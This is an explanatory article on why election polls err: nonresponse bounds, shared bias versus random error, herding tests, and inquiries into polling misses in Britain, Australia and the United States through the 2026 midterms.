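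Many people will also refuse the follow-up. Bailey notes that even academic surveys that spend months seeking answers struggle to reach a 40% response rate. The pollster then has to make an assumption about the people who refused twice.

In *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) studied a postal survey sent to 8,000 addresses after the 2020 election. Of those who answered the first request, 87.9% said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who answered only after a second request. Official turnout among eligible voters was 66.4%, which implied that 42.4% of the people who never answered had voted.

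A common shortcut is to assume that people who never answer resemble the most reluctant respondents. In the study by Li and colleagues, this would have put turnout above 80%. They instead assumed that, among people with the same demographic traits, voting had the same effect on the odds of answering the first request and the second. Their model projected the decline in turnout onto people who never answered, and its estimates came very close to the official turnout.

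This success is stronger evidence than exists for most selection models, because there was an official figure to check against. But nobody can test the assumption using the survey data alone, and the result doesn't show that the assumption would hold for opinions about, say, taxes. If people's interest in politics changed between the two requests, the model could correct too much or too little.

### Bounds that assume nothing

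A pollster who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the full range of possible answers, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. If a share r of people answer and a share s of them hold an opinion, the true share must be between two limits:

lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

With a 6% response rate and 50% support among respondents, overall support could be anywhere from 3%, if no nonrespondent holds the opinion, to 97%, if all of them do. The width of this range always equals the share of people who did not answer, here 94 points, so interviewing more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow it.

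Georgetown University describes an example from Bailey's book, a *New York Times* poll that called 400,000 people to get 4,000 respondents. Its published margin of error was 1.5 points. But if respondents were evenly split on a question and nothing were assumed about nonrespondents, the share of all the people called who held a given view could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%.

Jeff Dominitz and Manski proposed in 2024 that pollsters report a total margin of error, which allows for what nonrespondents might think as well as for sampling error. Chooi reports that this total margin was about 49 points for a poll with a published margin of about 3. With a response rate of 2%, the lowest and highest possible values are 98 points apart, so an estimate in the middle could be wrong by up to 49 points either way.

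The main objection is that such bounds are too wide to use. They cannot show who is ahead in any ordinary election, and they are almost equally wide for every poll with a low response rate, however carefully designed. Experience also suggests that the extremes are very unlikely. In the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, polls' leads were off by an average of 3.3 points, according to Pasek and colleagues. The bounds still show how much of a poll's apparent precision comes from assumptions about people who did not answer.

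The midpoint of the range is a poor estimate of opinion. If 80% of respondents support a law and the response rate is 6%, the limits are 4.8% and 98.8%, and their midpoint is 51.8%. Using midpoints would make almost every issue look evenly divided, even issues on which the public largely agrees.

A compromise is to assume a plausible limit on how much respondents and nonrespondents differ. If the difference is at most 10 points and 94% of people don't answer, the largest possible bias is 9.4 points. A poll showing 50% support would then have a range of 40.6% to 59.4%, before allowing for sampling error. Past elections can help a pollster choose the limit for voting questions, but most other opinions have no such record. If the limit is too small, the range may exclude the true figure. A 10-point limit would have been too small for the *Literary Digest*, whose respondents and nonrespondents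 differed by 18 points in Lusinchi's estimate.

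## How accurate are election polls over many elections?

Weighting, selection models and follow-up surveys all rely on assumptions that a pollster can't check from the survey alone. An election provides an outside check, because officials count every vote.

### What an election can test

Apart from chance, a poll can miss an election result because its sample overrepresents one candidate's supporters, because its likely-voter model misjudges who will vote, or because voters change their minds after the interview. Comparing the poll with the result shows only the sum of these errors. Suppose a sample overstates a candidate's lead by 4 points, the likely-voter model understates it by 3, and the candidate gains 1 point in the final days. The poll then matches the result despite its biased sample. A poll with a perfect sample, the same likely-voter model and the same late change would miss by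 4 points.

Researchers need other evidence to separate these errors. They can interview the same people again after the election to look for late changes of mind, and check official records to see who voted.

Election results can also only show how well a poll measured the views of people who vote. If a survey of all adults describes voters well and nonvoters badly, the result won't reveal the problem. Researchers can't use the result to check unpublished polls either. Pasek and colleagues point out that many campaign polls stay private, while sponsors may release others because the findings suit the story they want to tell.

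### The record in 45 countries

The broadest record comes from *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2018), which covers 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. Jennings and Wlezien averaged the polls taken on the same day and compared the averages with each party's or candidate's share of the vote. The average error was almost 4 points 150 to 200 days before an election, about 3 points at 50 days, and less than 2 points on the eve of the election. Early polls may have been right when they were taken, so polls from the final week are a fairer test of accuracy.

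For that week, Jennings and Wlezien had 1,339 polls covering 220 elections in 32 countries. The average absolute error was about 2 points per party, which in a two-party race means about 4 points in the lead. It varied with the type of election and the size of the party:

| | Average absolute error in a party's share |
|---|---|
| Presidential elections | 2.7 points |
| Legislative elections | 1.8 points |
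| – under proportional representation | 1.6 points |
| – in single-member districts | 2.3 points |
| – parties with at least 20% of the vote | 2.3 points |
| – parties with less than 20% | 1.3 points |

Jennings and Wlezien use sampling theory to explain the larger errors for big parties, since chance variation is greatest for shares near 50%. Nonresponse has a similar effect. If a party's supporters are 10% less likely to answer than everyone else, a party with 40% of the vote gets 37.5% in the poll, while a party with 10% gets 9.1%. The parties competing to govern therefore tend to have the largest errors.

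Sampling error explains only a small part of the total error in polls. In the 16 countries with data on sample sizes, random sampling alone would have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8. Because independent errors add up as squares, eliminating sampling error would have reduced the average only to about 1.7 points.

Polling errors did not grow over time. They averaged 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s, 2.1 in the 1960s and 1970s, and 2.0 from 2000 on. In 11 countries with regular polling since 1977, they fell by roughly 0.8 points over 40 years. That decline is less certain than the lack of an increase, because it was not statistically significant when Jennings and Wlezien measured errors in the lead instead of in each party's share.

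This record is reassuring about averages of polls but is weaker evidence about individual polls. As response rates fell, individual polls may have become less accurate while their errors increasingly canceled out in the average, or better weighting may have made up for the loss of respondents. Jennings and Wlezien favor the explanation that pollsters adapted, but they lacked enough detail about each poll's methods to test it.

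The more recent *A Moving Target?* examines 794 polls from Britain's 21 postwar general elections and an updated version of the international dataset. It finds that a substantial part of the variation in error lies between elections, so polls of the same election tend to be accurate or inaccurate together. In a comment on *Survey Statistics*, a researcher describes a similar study of 6,375 polls from 318 US Senate elections between 1990 and 2022. Errors became smaller but more uniform over that period. Uniform errors are harder to remove by averaging, so smaller errors in individual polls need not make the average much more accurate.

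### Random error and shared bias

Suppose five polls of one election put a candidate at 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, and the candidate wins 49%. Each poll is within 2 points of the polls' average of 52%, but that average is 3 points too high. The differences among the polls are random variation, and the 3 points are a bias that they share.

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) separated bias from variance in 4,221 polls taken during the last three weeks of 608 US state-level election campaigns from 1998 to 2014. Some elections had only a few polls, whose average could be wrong by chance, so the researchers used a multilevel model that combined information across elections.

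The table gives errors in the Republican's share of the two-party vote. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The ranges in the last row account only for random sampling error.

| | Senate | Governor | President, by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of a poll | 3.7 points | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Typical error expected from random sampling | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
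| Average size of the shared bias | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 95% ranges that included the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |

Late changes of mind probably explain little of this, because polls taken a month before the election had about the same typical error as those taken a week before.

Across all three offices, the typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margin of error implies. A poll of 800 people usually reports a margin of 3.5 points, which implies a typical error of about 1.8 points (3.5 divided by 1.96). The gap is partly due to bias and partly due to most pollsters calculating the margin as if they had not weighted their data. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that correcting this calculation would widen the margin by 30% for some leading polls.

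Doubling the margin of error is a useful rule for ordinary polls but works poorly for very small or very large samples. When a reader of *Survey Statistics* objected that bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, Gelman, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary rather than a general principle. If a poll has a bias of 2 points, its typical error is about 1.3 times what chance alone would produce in a random sample of 400, and about four times in a sample of 10,000.

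Several causes could make polls of the same election err in the same direction. Pollsters miss many of the same people, correct for nonresponse in similar ways and use similar likely-voter models, so an unexpected surge in turnout affects them all. Respondents may also misreport their intentions to every pollster. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that when polls of a state's Senate race overestimated a party's support, polls of its presidential race that year tended to overestimate the same party's support (correlation 0.50).

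Over the whole period, however, the errors were centered near zero and didn't consistently favor either party, so a pollster couldn't have removed the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. Pasek and colleagues report that polls have underestimated Democrats and Republicans about equally often since the 1930s, although presidential polls underestimated the Republican in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

Polls outside the United States also show shared bias. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) examined 157 polls from the last month before five Spanish elections between 1996 and 2011. Pollsters collectively missed the gap between the two main parties by 7 points. Extending the latest trend in the polls usually gave a better forecast than averaging them, so voters may still have been changing their preferences when polling ended. Five elections are too few to establish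 how much of the error came from these late changes.

### What averaging twenty polls can fix

Polling averages are popular because they reduce random error. If every poll has the same typical random error and the same bias, the typical error of an average of k polls is:

typical error of the average = √( shared bias² + random error² / k )

Suppose twenty polls each interview 1,000 people in a close two-candidate race, and their average shows a 3-point lead. The typical error from chance is 3.2 points for the lead in a single poll. Averaging the twenty polls divides this error by √20, reducing it to 0.7 points.

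For the shared bias, take the average of about 2 points in a candidate's share that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found. If biases follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in the share, or 5 points in the lead. Assuming that nothing except the polls indicates who is ahead, the leader's chance of winning is the probability that the polls have not overstated the lead by more than 3 points:

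| | One poll | Average of 20 polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random error in the lead | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Typical shared bias in the lead | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical total error in the lead | 5.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Leader's chance of winning, ignoring shared bias | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| Leader's chance of winning, allowing for shared bias | 69% | 72% |

The leader loses more than one time in four, although someone who ignored shared bias would treat the race as settled. Having twenty polls instead of one raises the leader's chance of winning by only 3 percentage points, and even a thousand polls would leave it at about 73%. With the smaller bias found in presidential polls, the chance based on twenty polls would be about 83%.

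Real polls have done slightly worse than this calculation suggests. Individual US polls since 1998 have missed the lead by an average of 5.9 points, according to *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, an analysis in forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin. The candidate ahead in a poll won 56% of the time when the lead was less than 3 points, almost 70% of the time when it was 3 to 6 points, and 86% of the time when it was 6 to 10 points. These figures include presidential primaries, which are harder to poll than general elections.

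Shared bias matters even more when an outcome depends on several states. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in the polling averages of three states and has a 28% chance of losing each one. If the errors were independent, the chance of losing all three would be about 2%. If the polls missed by the same amount in every state, that chance would be 28%. The actual chance is usually between these two figures, so a forecaster who assumes independence will be far too confident that the candidate will win at least one of the states.

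Polling averages measure changes in support more reliably than its level, because a constant bias cancels out when one average is compared with another. But if willingness to answer polls changes during a campaign, as it did in 2012, the average also shows a false swing.

### Herding

The value of an average also depends on pollsters working independently. AAPOR's *Election Polling Resources* defines herding as pollsters using existing polls to adjust how they present their own. A pollster might change the weighting until the result resembles other polls, or withhold a result that looks too unusual.

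Herding can make sense for a single firm, because an isolated mistake damages its reputation more than a mistake that everyone makes. Other polls also contain information, so moving toward them may reduce the firm's error. But readers who average the polls then count some of that information more than once. *Robo-Polls* (Clinton and Rogers, 2013) gives an extreme example in which 99 pollsters adjust their results to match one respected poll, so that all hundred polls together contain only as much information as that one.

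Even in a milder case, polls can agree more closely while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose the first of twenty polls overstates a lead by 3 points by chance, and the errors in the other nineteen average zero. The average of all twenty is only 0.15 points too high. If each of the other nineteen pollsters instead publishes the midpoint between their own result and the first poll, the differences among those nineteen shrink by half, but the average of all twenty is about 1.6 points too high, roughly ten times the original error.

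The simplest test for herding is whether polls agree more closely than chance should allow. If twenty polls of a close race each have 1,000 respondents, about six should show a lead more than 3.2 points from the average. If nearly all of them are within a point, some pollsters may have adjusted or withheld their results. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) uses a version of this test, with a statistical model in which each pollster obtains a result, estimates the consensus of other polls and then publishes an adjusted figure. The main evidence for herding in this model is how closely national polls agree in the last ten days of a campaign.

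However, weighting by past vote also brings polls closer together, even when no pollster copies another. If all twenty pollsters use it and 90% of each party's past voters remain loyal, chance variation remains only within the two groups of past voters, and the typical random error in the lead falls from 3.2 points to about 1.9. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Herding, or judgment?* makes a related argument, that expert decisions about who will vote can easily look like herding to outsiders.

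The timing of polls allows a more specific test, because pollsters can copy only results that already exist. Pasek and colleagues measured how far each poll was from the average of other polls in the previous seven days and in the following seven. Polls that are consistently closer to earlier results than to later ones suggest copying. This method can miss herding when opinion is stable, because the earlier and later averages are then nearly the same, or when all pollsters herd, because later pollsters will have copied the earlier results too.

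Clinton and Rogers compared 106 automated telephone polls with 53 live-interviewer polls from the 2012 Republican presidential primaries. Live-interviewer polls had a better reputation, but the two kinds were about equally accurate overall. However, automated polls conducted before any live-interviewer poll in the state had errors about 3.2 points larger than those conducted afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for differences among the states and their contests.

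Automated pollsters would produce this pattern if they were adjusting their results to match the live interviews. But only 17 automated polls preceded the live interviews, 12 of them from a single firm, and most of the effect came from three states that voted on the same day. Those contests may have been harder to poll, and Clinton and Rogers call their evidence only suggestive.

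## What caused the largest recent polling errors?

Investigators of a large polling miss usually consider unbalanced samples, faulty likely-voter models, late changes of mind, and respondents concealing their choice as possible causes. Each cause leaves different evidence, so an inquiry can often rule some out even when it can't prove which one was responsible.

### The United Kingdom in 2015

The final polls before the May 2015 general election showed the Conservatives and Labour about level. The Conservatives won by about 6.5 points and gained a majority in Parliament. Two industry bodies, the British Polling Council and the Market Research Society, set up an inquiry. It was led by the survey methodologist Patrick Sturgis and reported in 2016.

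The inquiry blamed unrepresentative samples. Pollsters had interviewed too many Labour voters and too few Conservatives, and their weighting had not corrected the imbalance. A late swing to the Conservatives could explain at most about 1 point of the error in the lead. The inquiry also rejected misreporting, question wording and the treatment of postal voters as significant causes, and found that turnout weighting had mattered little. The final polls agreed with each other more closely than chance would predict, and the inquiry could not rule out herding.

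The strongest evidence came from two surveys that selected people at random and interviewed them at home after the election. The British Election Study found a Conservative lead of about 8 points, and the British Social Attitudes survey found one of about 6. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the political scientist John Curtice found that Labour led by 6 points among people whom interviewers reached on their first visit, while the Conservatives led by 11 among those who took three to six visits to reach. Some people may have falsely claimed to have voted for the winner, but that would not easily explain this difference. A poll completed in two or three days mostly reaches people who are easy to contact.

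Before the 2017 election, several British pollsters changed their turnout models to avoid underestimating the Conservatives again. The new models gave less weight to groups with low past turnout, such as young people, which helped cause the polls to underestimate Labour. The final polls gave the Conservatives an average lead of about 7 points, but they won by 2.5 points.

### The United States in 2016

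National polls were fairly accurate in 2016. According to Pasek and colleagues, polls from the last two weeks of the campaign missed the popular-vote margin by an average of 2.1 points, less than in 2012. State polls missed by 5.7 points, and they mattered more because the presidency is decided state by state.

The AAPOR committee that investigated, led by Kennedy, found several causes, including the failure of many state polls to weight by education and late decisions by voters. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania said they decided in the final week, and they favored Donald Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. If Wisconsin's late deciders had previously been evenly split, their decisions moved the state's margin by about 4 points (13% of 30), roughly half of the polls' error there. These figures rely on voters' own accounts of when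 they decided.

The committee also considered turnout, which had changed since 2012 in ways that favored Trump in some places. It could not say exactly how much each cause contributed.

### Australia in 2019

Australian polls usually report a two-party figure, which divides all votes between Labor and the conservative Coalition according to voters' lower preferences. Every final poll before the May 2019 election put Labor between 51% and 52%. The Coalition won with 51.5%, so the polls were off by 5 to 7 points on the margin.

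Voting is compulsory in Australia and turnout was about 92%, so a faulty turnout model is an unlikely explanation. An inquiry led by the survey researcher Darren Pennay concluded in 2020 that the samples had probably included too many educated and politically engaged people, and that pollsters had not corrected for this, so the polls overrepresented Labor voters. As in Britain, the final polls were suspiciously close to one another, and the inquiry could not rule out herding. The pollsters shared little of their raw data, so the inquiry relied more on inference than the British one did.

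### The United States in 2020

National polling errors were larger in 2020 than in 2016. Pasek and colleagues calculate that late national polls in 2020 missed the presidential lead by 4.1 points on average, and that late polls for all offices overstated Democrats by 4.6 points.

AAPOR's task force on these polls, which Clinton chaired, tested and rejected the explanations from 2016. By then, most pollsters weighted by education. Few voters decided in the last week, and those who did split about evenly. Neither the mix of ages, races and education levels in the polls nor mistakes about which respondents would vote could explain the error.

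Nonresponse was the remaining explanation, but the task force could not prove it or determine which kind caused the errors. Democrats may have been more willing than Republicans to answer, as Clinton and two colleagues later found in 12 states. The Republicans who answered may have been less favorable to Trump than those who did not. The polls may also have missed new voters. The task force could not distinguish these possibilities without knowing how nonrespondents had voted, which official records don't show.

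### The United States in 2024

Pasek and colleagues examined 611 late polls of the 2024 election, counting each race in a survey as a separate poll. The table gives average absolute errors in the lead for polls from the last two weeks of each campaign.

| | 2020 | 2024 | Overstatement of Democrats, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, national | 4.1 points | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| President, by state | 4.8 points | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
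| Senate | 6.0 points | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Governor | 7.3 points | 5.0 points | 3.8 points |
| House districts | 7.1 points | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |
| All contests | 5.3 points | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |

State presidential polls had their smallest average error since 1944, partly because of where pollsters worked. More than 60% of the late state polls covered seven swing states, where the average error was 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 in the other states. Fifteen states had no late public poll.

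Most of the remaining error was in one direction, and the task force traced it to three groups. Republicans in Republican-leaning counties were less likely to be in the samples than Democrats in the same counties. Hispanic voters moved toward Trump more than the polls showed. People who had skipped the 2020 election but voted in 2024 leaned Republican, and the polls underestimated their number.

Geographic weighting can't solve the problem with the first group. A pollster could interview the right number of people in a rural county and still get too many of its Democrats. The evidence on Hispanic voters is less firm because the polls disagreed widely, with some putting Harris ahead by 25 points and others putting her behind. The benchmark for judging those polls also came largely from post-election surveys, which have errors too.

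Turnout accounts for a moderate share of the overstatement. It rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden, while most pollsters assumed that voters would be distributed much as they had been four years earlier. Among pollsters who described their methods to the task force, those whose likely-voter models used voter-file records or several characteristics of each voter were more accurate than those who relied on people's own statements. Those who gave each respondent a probability of voting also did better than those who sorted people into voters and nonvoters.

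Many commentators suspected pollsters of herding, or copying one another, because the swing-state polls agreed so closely. The leads in these polls typically differed from their state's average by 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020. When the task force compared each poll with other firms' earlier and later results, it found statistically significant signs of herding at only one firm. The test could have missed some herding because opinion barely moved during the campaign. But a variation of 2.3 points is plausible even without herding. Among polls of 1,000 people, chance alone would produce a variation of 3.2 points, and the expected variation would fall to 1.9 if all the polls weighted by past vote.

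### The size of the 2026 error

In November 2025, a year before the midterms, polls underestimated support for the Democratic candidates for governor in New Jersey and Virginia. *The Case For a Polling Miss (For Both Parties)* (Cowan, 2026) reports that polls had Mikie Sherrill winning New Jersey by about 5 points, and that she won by just under 15. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger led by 10.2 points in the RealClearPolitics average and won by about 15, according to *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (Draeger, 2025).

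In 2026 the polls correctly pointed to Democratic gains but understated them. Pollsters measure the national House race with a generic ballot, a question about which party's candidate people will support in their district. The final polls gave Democrats a lead of about 9 points. With more than 116 million votes counted, Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026) relayed a lead of 13.5 points. An unofficial count of 117 million votes by The Green Papers, a website that compiles election results, gives Democrats 56.0% and Republicans 42.4%, a 13.6-point lead, or 13.9 if minor parties are left out. Many of the uncounted ballots were in heavily Democratic California, so analysts expected the final lead to approach 14 points.

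Estimates of the miss differ mainly because analysts compared different polls with different results:

| | Polls used | Result used | Understatement of Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothschild, national House vote | Silver Bulletin's final average, 8.9 points | Projection of about 13 points, the day after the election | About 4 points |
| Morris, national House vote | Final three weeks, about 9 points | Projection of about 14 points | About 5 points |
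| Morris, generic ballot and individual races | Averages from the final three weeks | Races with at least 95% of votes reported | 3.5 points |

The first estimate comes from *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026), an article for the news site Axios. That estimate becomes 4.7 points when the same polling average is compared with the later count of 13.6. The other two come from *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). The overall figure of 3.5 is smaller because polls of individual Senate, House and governor races missed by only about 3.3 points on average.

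In an analysis for Pew published on November 6 and updated on November 12, Keeter took a third approach, comparing averages from three polling sites with the results of 27 Senate and governor races and an estimate of the national House vote. He also concluded that polls got the direction right and generally understated how well Democrats did.

These choices explain why Rothschild calls the 2026 miss larger than the 2016 miss, while Morris ranks it fourth since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. In 2016, national polls did well and state polls did badly, but in 2026 the national figure was further off.

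Some races also had much larger errors than the average. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, found that the RealClearPolitics averages showed the Democrats trailing in the races for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina, both of which they won.

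### Did pollsters misjudge who would vote?

Morris attributes most of the 2026 polling error to likely-voter models, especially those that relied most on whether people had voted before. An invented example shows how such a model can fail even with a perfect sample. Of 1,000 registered voters, 600 vote regularly and are evenly split between the parties. The other 400 vote irregularly, and 260 of them prefer the Democrats and 140 the Republicans. In past midterms, 80% of regular voters and 20% of irregular voters turned out. This year, anger at the president raises turnout among the irregular Democrats to 30%.

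| | Forecast from past turnout | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular voters, Democratic | 240 | 240 |
| Regular voters, Republican | 240 | 240 |
| Irregular voters, Democratic | 52 | 78 |
| Irregular voters, Republican | 28 | 28 |
| Democratic lead | 4.3 points | 8.5 points |

The poll understates the Democrats' lead by about 4 points, although everyone answered it truthfully.

Morris's main evidence comes from his newsletter's polls, conducted with the firm Verasight. The polls weight all adults so that their recalled vote matches the 2024 result, which Trump won by 1.5 points. But among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had won the 2024 vote by 5.2 points. The Voter Poll, a survey of the 2026 electorate, found almost exactly the same margin among people who did vote. The definite voters in the September and October polls favored Democrats for the House by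 15.2 points, which was close to the result, while the newsletter's final published figure was 12 points.

Respondents also switched parties at about the right rate. In the newsletter's last poll, 9% of definite voters who had backed Trump in 2024 supported Democrats for the House, compared with 7% in the Voter Poll. If the sample had missed people who were abandoning Trump, the newsletter's figure should have been lower than the Voter Poll's.

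Other polls show that the way pollsters define likely voters could produce an error of this size. *The Likely Voter Screen* (Cowan, 2026) describes a September poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in which Democrats led by 8 points among registered voters and by 15 among likely voters. Cowan thought at the time that the narrow definition of a likely voter was exaggerating the Democrats' lead, but the likely-voter figure turned out to be closer to the result.

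Still, one pollster's data can't show what went wrong at dozens of others. People also tend to overstate how likely they are to vote, so the group who said they would definitely vote was probably larger than the group who did. The preferences of these self-described definite voters may have matched those of real voters partly by luck. Morris's polls were also weighted by recalled vote, so they would have had roughly the right balance of past Trump and Harris voters among all adults even if one side had been much less willing to answer.

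The finding is also in tension with the lesson of 2024, when models that used voting records outperformed those that relied on people's own statements. Voting records are a good guide when the same kinds of people turn out as before, but in 2026 people's stated intentions gave information about enthusiasm that their records did not.

### Did pollsters assume the 2024 electorate?

Rothschild raises the related possibility that weighting contributed to the error. Pollsters had underestimated Trump in three presidential elections, and many weighted by party or past vote to avoid doing so again. If Trump's voters then stayed home, a sample of likely voters weighted to match the 2024 result would contain too many of them.

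The effect can be estimated from the Voter Poll figures that Morris reports. Harris's 2024 voters backed Democrats over Republicans by 97% to 2%, Trump's backed Republicans by 91% to 7%, and people who had not voted in 2024 backed Democrats by 71% to 25%. The estimates below assume that this last group cast 10% of the votes. The first column uses the Voter Poll's estimate that people who voted in 2026 had favored Harris by about 5 points in 2024, and the second uses the 2024 result.

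| | Electorate that favored Harris by 5 points | Electorate that favored Trump by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for Harris in 2024 | 47.5% | 44.25% |
| Voted for Trump in 2024 | 42.5% | 45.75% |
| Did not vote in 2024 | 10% | 10% |
| Democratic lead for the House | 14.0 points | 8.2 points |

The wrong mix of voters would turn a 14-point lead into one of about 8 points even if the poll measured every group's preferences perfectly.

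Most pollsters did not go that far. For *Total Recall Bias*, an analysis by the election research group State Navigate, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting collected the recalled vote from polls released since September. On average, it was 2.2 points more favorable to Democrats than the actual 2024 result. With that figure, the same calculation gives a Democratic lead of about 10 points, which would account for nearly 4 points of the polls' 5-point error. This estimate is rough because about half of the polls did not publish their recalled vote and some of the others covered single states.

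The 2025 election in Virginia supports the explanation. A month before the vote, the average recalled vote in Virginia polls matched the state's 2024 result. But according to the exit poll, people who voted in 2025 had favored Harris by 11.7 points, about 6 points more than the state had in 2024. State Navigate did not weight its Virginia polls by past vote, and their samples came within 0.3 points of the exit poll's figure.

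Before the election, pollsters feared that former Trump voters would no longer admit how they had voted. Nuttycombe and colleagues also estimated that this would make a typical poll understate Democrats by 1 to 2 points. Morris's comparison of party switchers seems to count against the idea, since the Trump voters in his poll were not unusually loyal. But the Voter Poll also relied on people's memories of how they voted in 2024. If former Trump voters hid their past vote in both surveys, the comparison would not reveal it.

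Weighting to the 2024 electorate and using a model based on past turnout can both build the same false assumption into a poll. The calculation above can't separate their effects, but it suggests that pollsters' expectations about who would vote were a larger problem than their estimates of what each kind of voter thought.

### Did Democrats fail to answer?

Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take preelection polls. This simplest kind of nonresponse would on its own have made the polls overstate Democratic support, the opposite of the actual error. Even the Kansas poll that the *Washington Post* published but did not believe correctly showed the Democrat ahead in the state's Senate race.

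Nonresponse could still have made polls understate Democratic support if response rates differed among people with the same past vote. Morris acknowledges that his test can't exclude this. If Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats were less willing to take surveys than loyal ones, a sample could include the correct share of past Trump voters and still understate the Democrats. The 9% of switchers in his poll is evidence against this, but the comparison is valid only if the Voter Poll reached such people in the right numbers.

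Kellner (2026), a British polling expert, offers a rival explanation in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, attributing about half of the error to the way polls measured each of two groups. Polls that published results by age gave Democrats a lead of about 20 points among voters under 30, while a *New York Times* analysis of 25,000 voters found a lead of 41. Polls also had Democrats ahead by about 65 points among Black voters, compared with 80 in the same analysis, and by about 20 among Asian voters, compared with 30.

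The arithmetic is reasonable. If people under 30 cast 12% of the votes, a 21-point error in their lead would shift the national lead by about 2.5 points. However, the two parts of the explanation overlap, because many young voters are Black or Asian. The explanation also fits the state results, since some of the largest polling errors were in Texas and the Carolinas, which have large Hispanic or Black populations.

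Kellner recommends that pollsters check whether they recruit the right young people, but his figures don't show that recruitment was the problem. A likely-voter model can also distort a group's preferences by leaving out members who end up voting. In the invented example, Democrats led by 47 points among the irregular voters who turned out, but the model based on past turnout showed a lead of only 30. If young and minority Democrats with little voting history turned out in unusual numbers, such a model would have understated the Democratic lead among young and minority voters too.

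Bogus respondents may have contributed slightly to the errors in opt-in polls. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among the difficulties pollsters faced. If a tenth of a sample answered at random and split evenly, a true lead of 14 points would appear as 12.6. Nobody has yet measured whether this happened.

Some pollsters avoided most of the error. AtlasIntel's final national poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, and Rothschild notes that the firm also stood out for its accuracy in 2024. Since most polls erred in opposite directions in those two elections, a constant lean toward one party can't explain its success. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five firms' final polls in six close Senate races. Polls by the *New York Times* and Siena missed by an average of 2.1 points, AtlasIntel's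 by 2.4 and Emerson's by 7.15. Emerson polled only four of the races, so the ranking is a weak guide to which methods worked.

The best explanation so far for most of the 2026 polling error is that pollsters misjudged who would vote. This conclusion is less certain than the one about Britain's 2015 polls, which came from an inquiry with access to many pollsters' data and two independent random surveys. Once voter files are updated, pollsters can check which respondents voted and test their turnout models directly.

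### Is there a hidden group of voters?

A popular explanation for surprising results is that "shy voters" hide their support for an unpopular party or candidate from pollsters. This hypothesis became well known in Britain after the 1992 election, when polls had suggested a near tie but the Conservatives won by more than 7 points. Commentators spoke of "shy Tories," and later of "shy Trump voters." Shy voters differ from people who never respond because they take the poll but give a false answer or say they are undecided.

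If embarrassment caused the polling errors, people should conceal their vote most when speaking to another person. But in Britain in 2015, face-to-face surveys found the Conservative lead that online and telephone polls had missed. Kennedy's committee found no evidence that Trump did worse in 2016 polls when a live interviewer asked the question.

Coppock (2017), in *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, used a list experiment, which measures an opinion without requiring anyone to state it. Respondents saw a list of statements and reported only how many applied to them. For a random half, the list also included supporting Trump, so the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who supported him. The estimate was 29.6%, while 32.5% of the same 5,290 people said openly that they supported him. If many had been hiding their support, the list estimate should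 have been higher than the openly stated figure.

The 2020 errors provide another test of whether shy Trump voters misled the polls. Someone embarrassed to support Trump would have less reason to hide a vote for an ordinary Republican Senate candidate. Yet polls missed by more in races for senator and governor than in the presidential race. These tests can't rule out a few shy voters, but they make it unlikely that there were enough to explain errors of several points.

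A broader version of the idea is that a fixed group of conservatives refuses to take polls at all, so that polls always understate the right. The record of American polls across all offices doesn't fit this well. The figures through 2024 come from Pasek and colleagues and the last from Morris, who calculated it somewhat differently:

| Election | Average error in the lead |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Democrats overstated by 3.1 points |
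| 2018 | Democrats overstated by 0.1 points |
| 2020 | Democrats overstated by 4.6 points |
| 2022 | Republicans overstated by 0.6 points |
| 2024 | Democrats overstated by 2.7 points |
| 2026 | Republicans overstated by 3.5 points |

Defenders of the idea can reply, as Josh Marshall did, that these people vote only when Trump is on the ballot, which fits the small errors in 2018 and 2022. This might also help explain the reversal in 2026, if pollsters had given Trump's supporters more weight to make up for the missing ones, who then stayed home. Such a group may therefore still exist, but the reversal shows that its absence from polls doesn't always affect their accuracy in the same way. The effect depends on who votes and how pollsters have compensated.

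Irregular voters are hard to poll and predict, and they don't always favor the same party. In 2024, pollsters underestimated how many people who had skipped the 2020 presidential election would vote, and those people leaned Republican. In 2026, voters who had skipped the 2024 election favored Democrats by 46 points.

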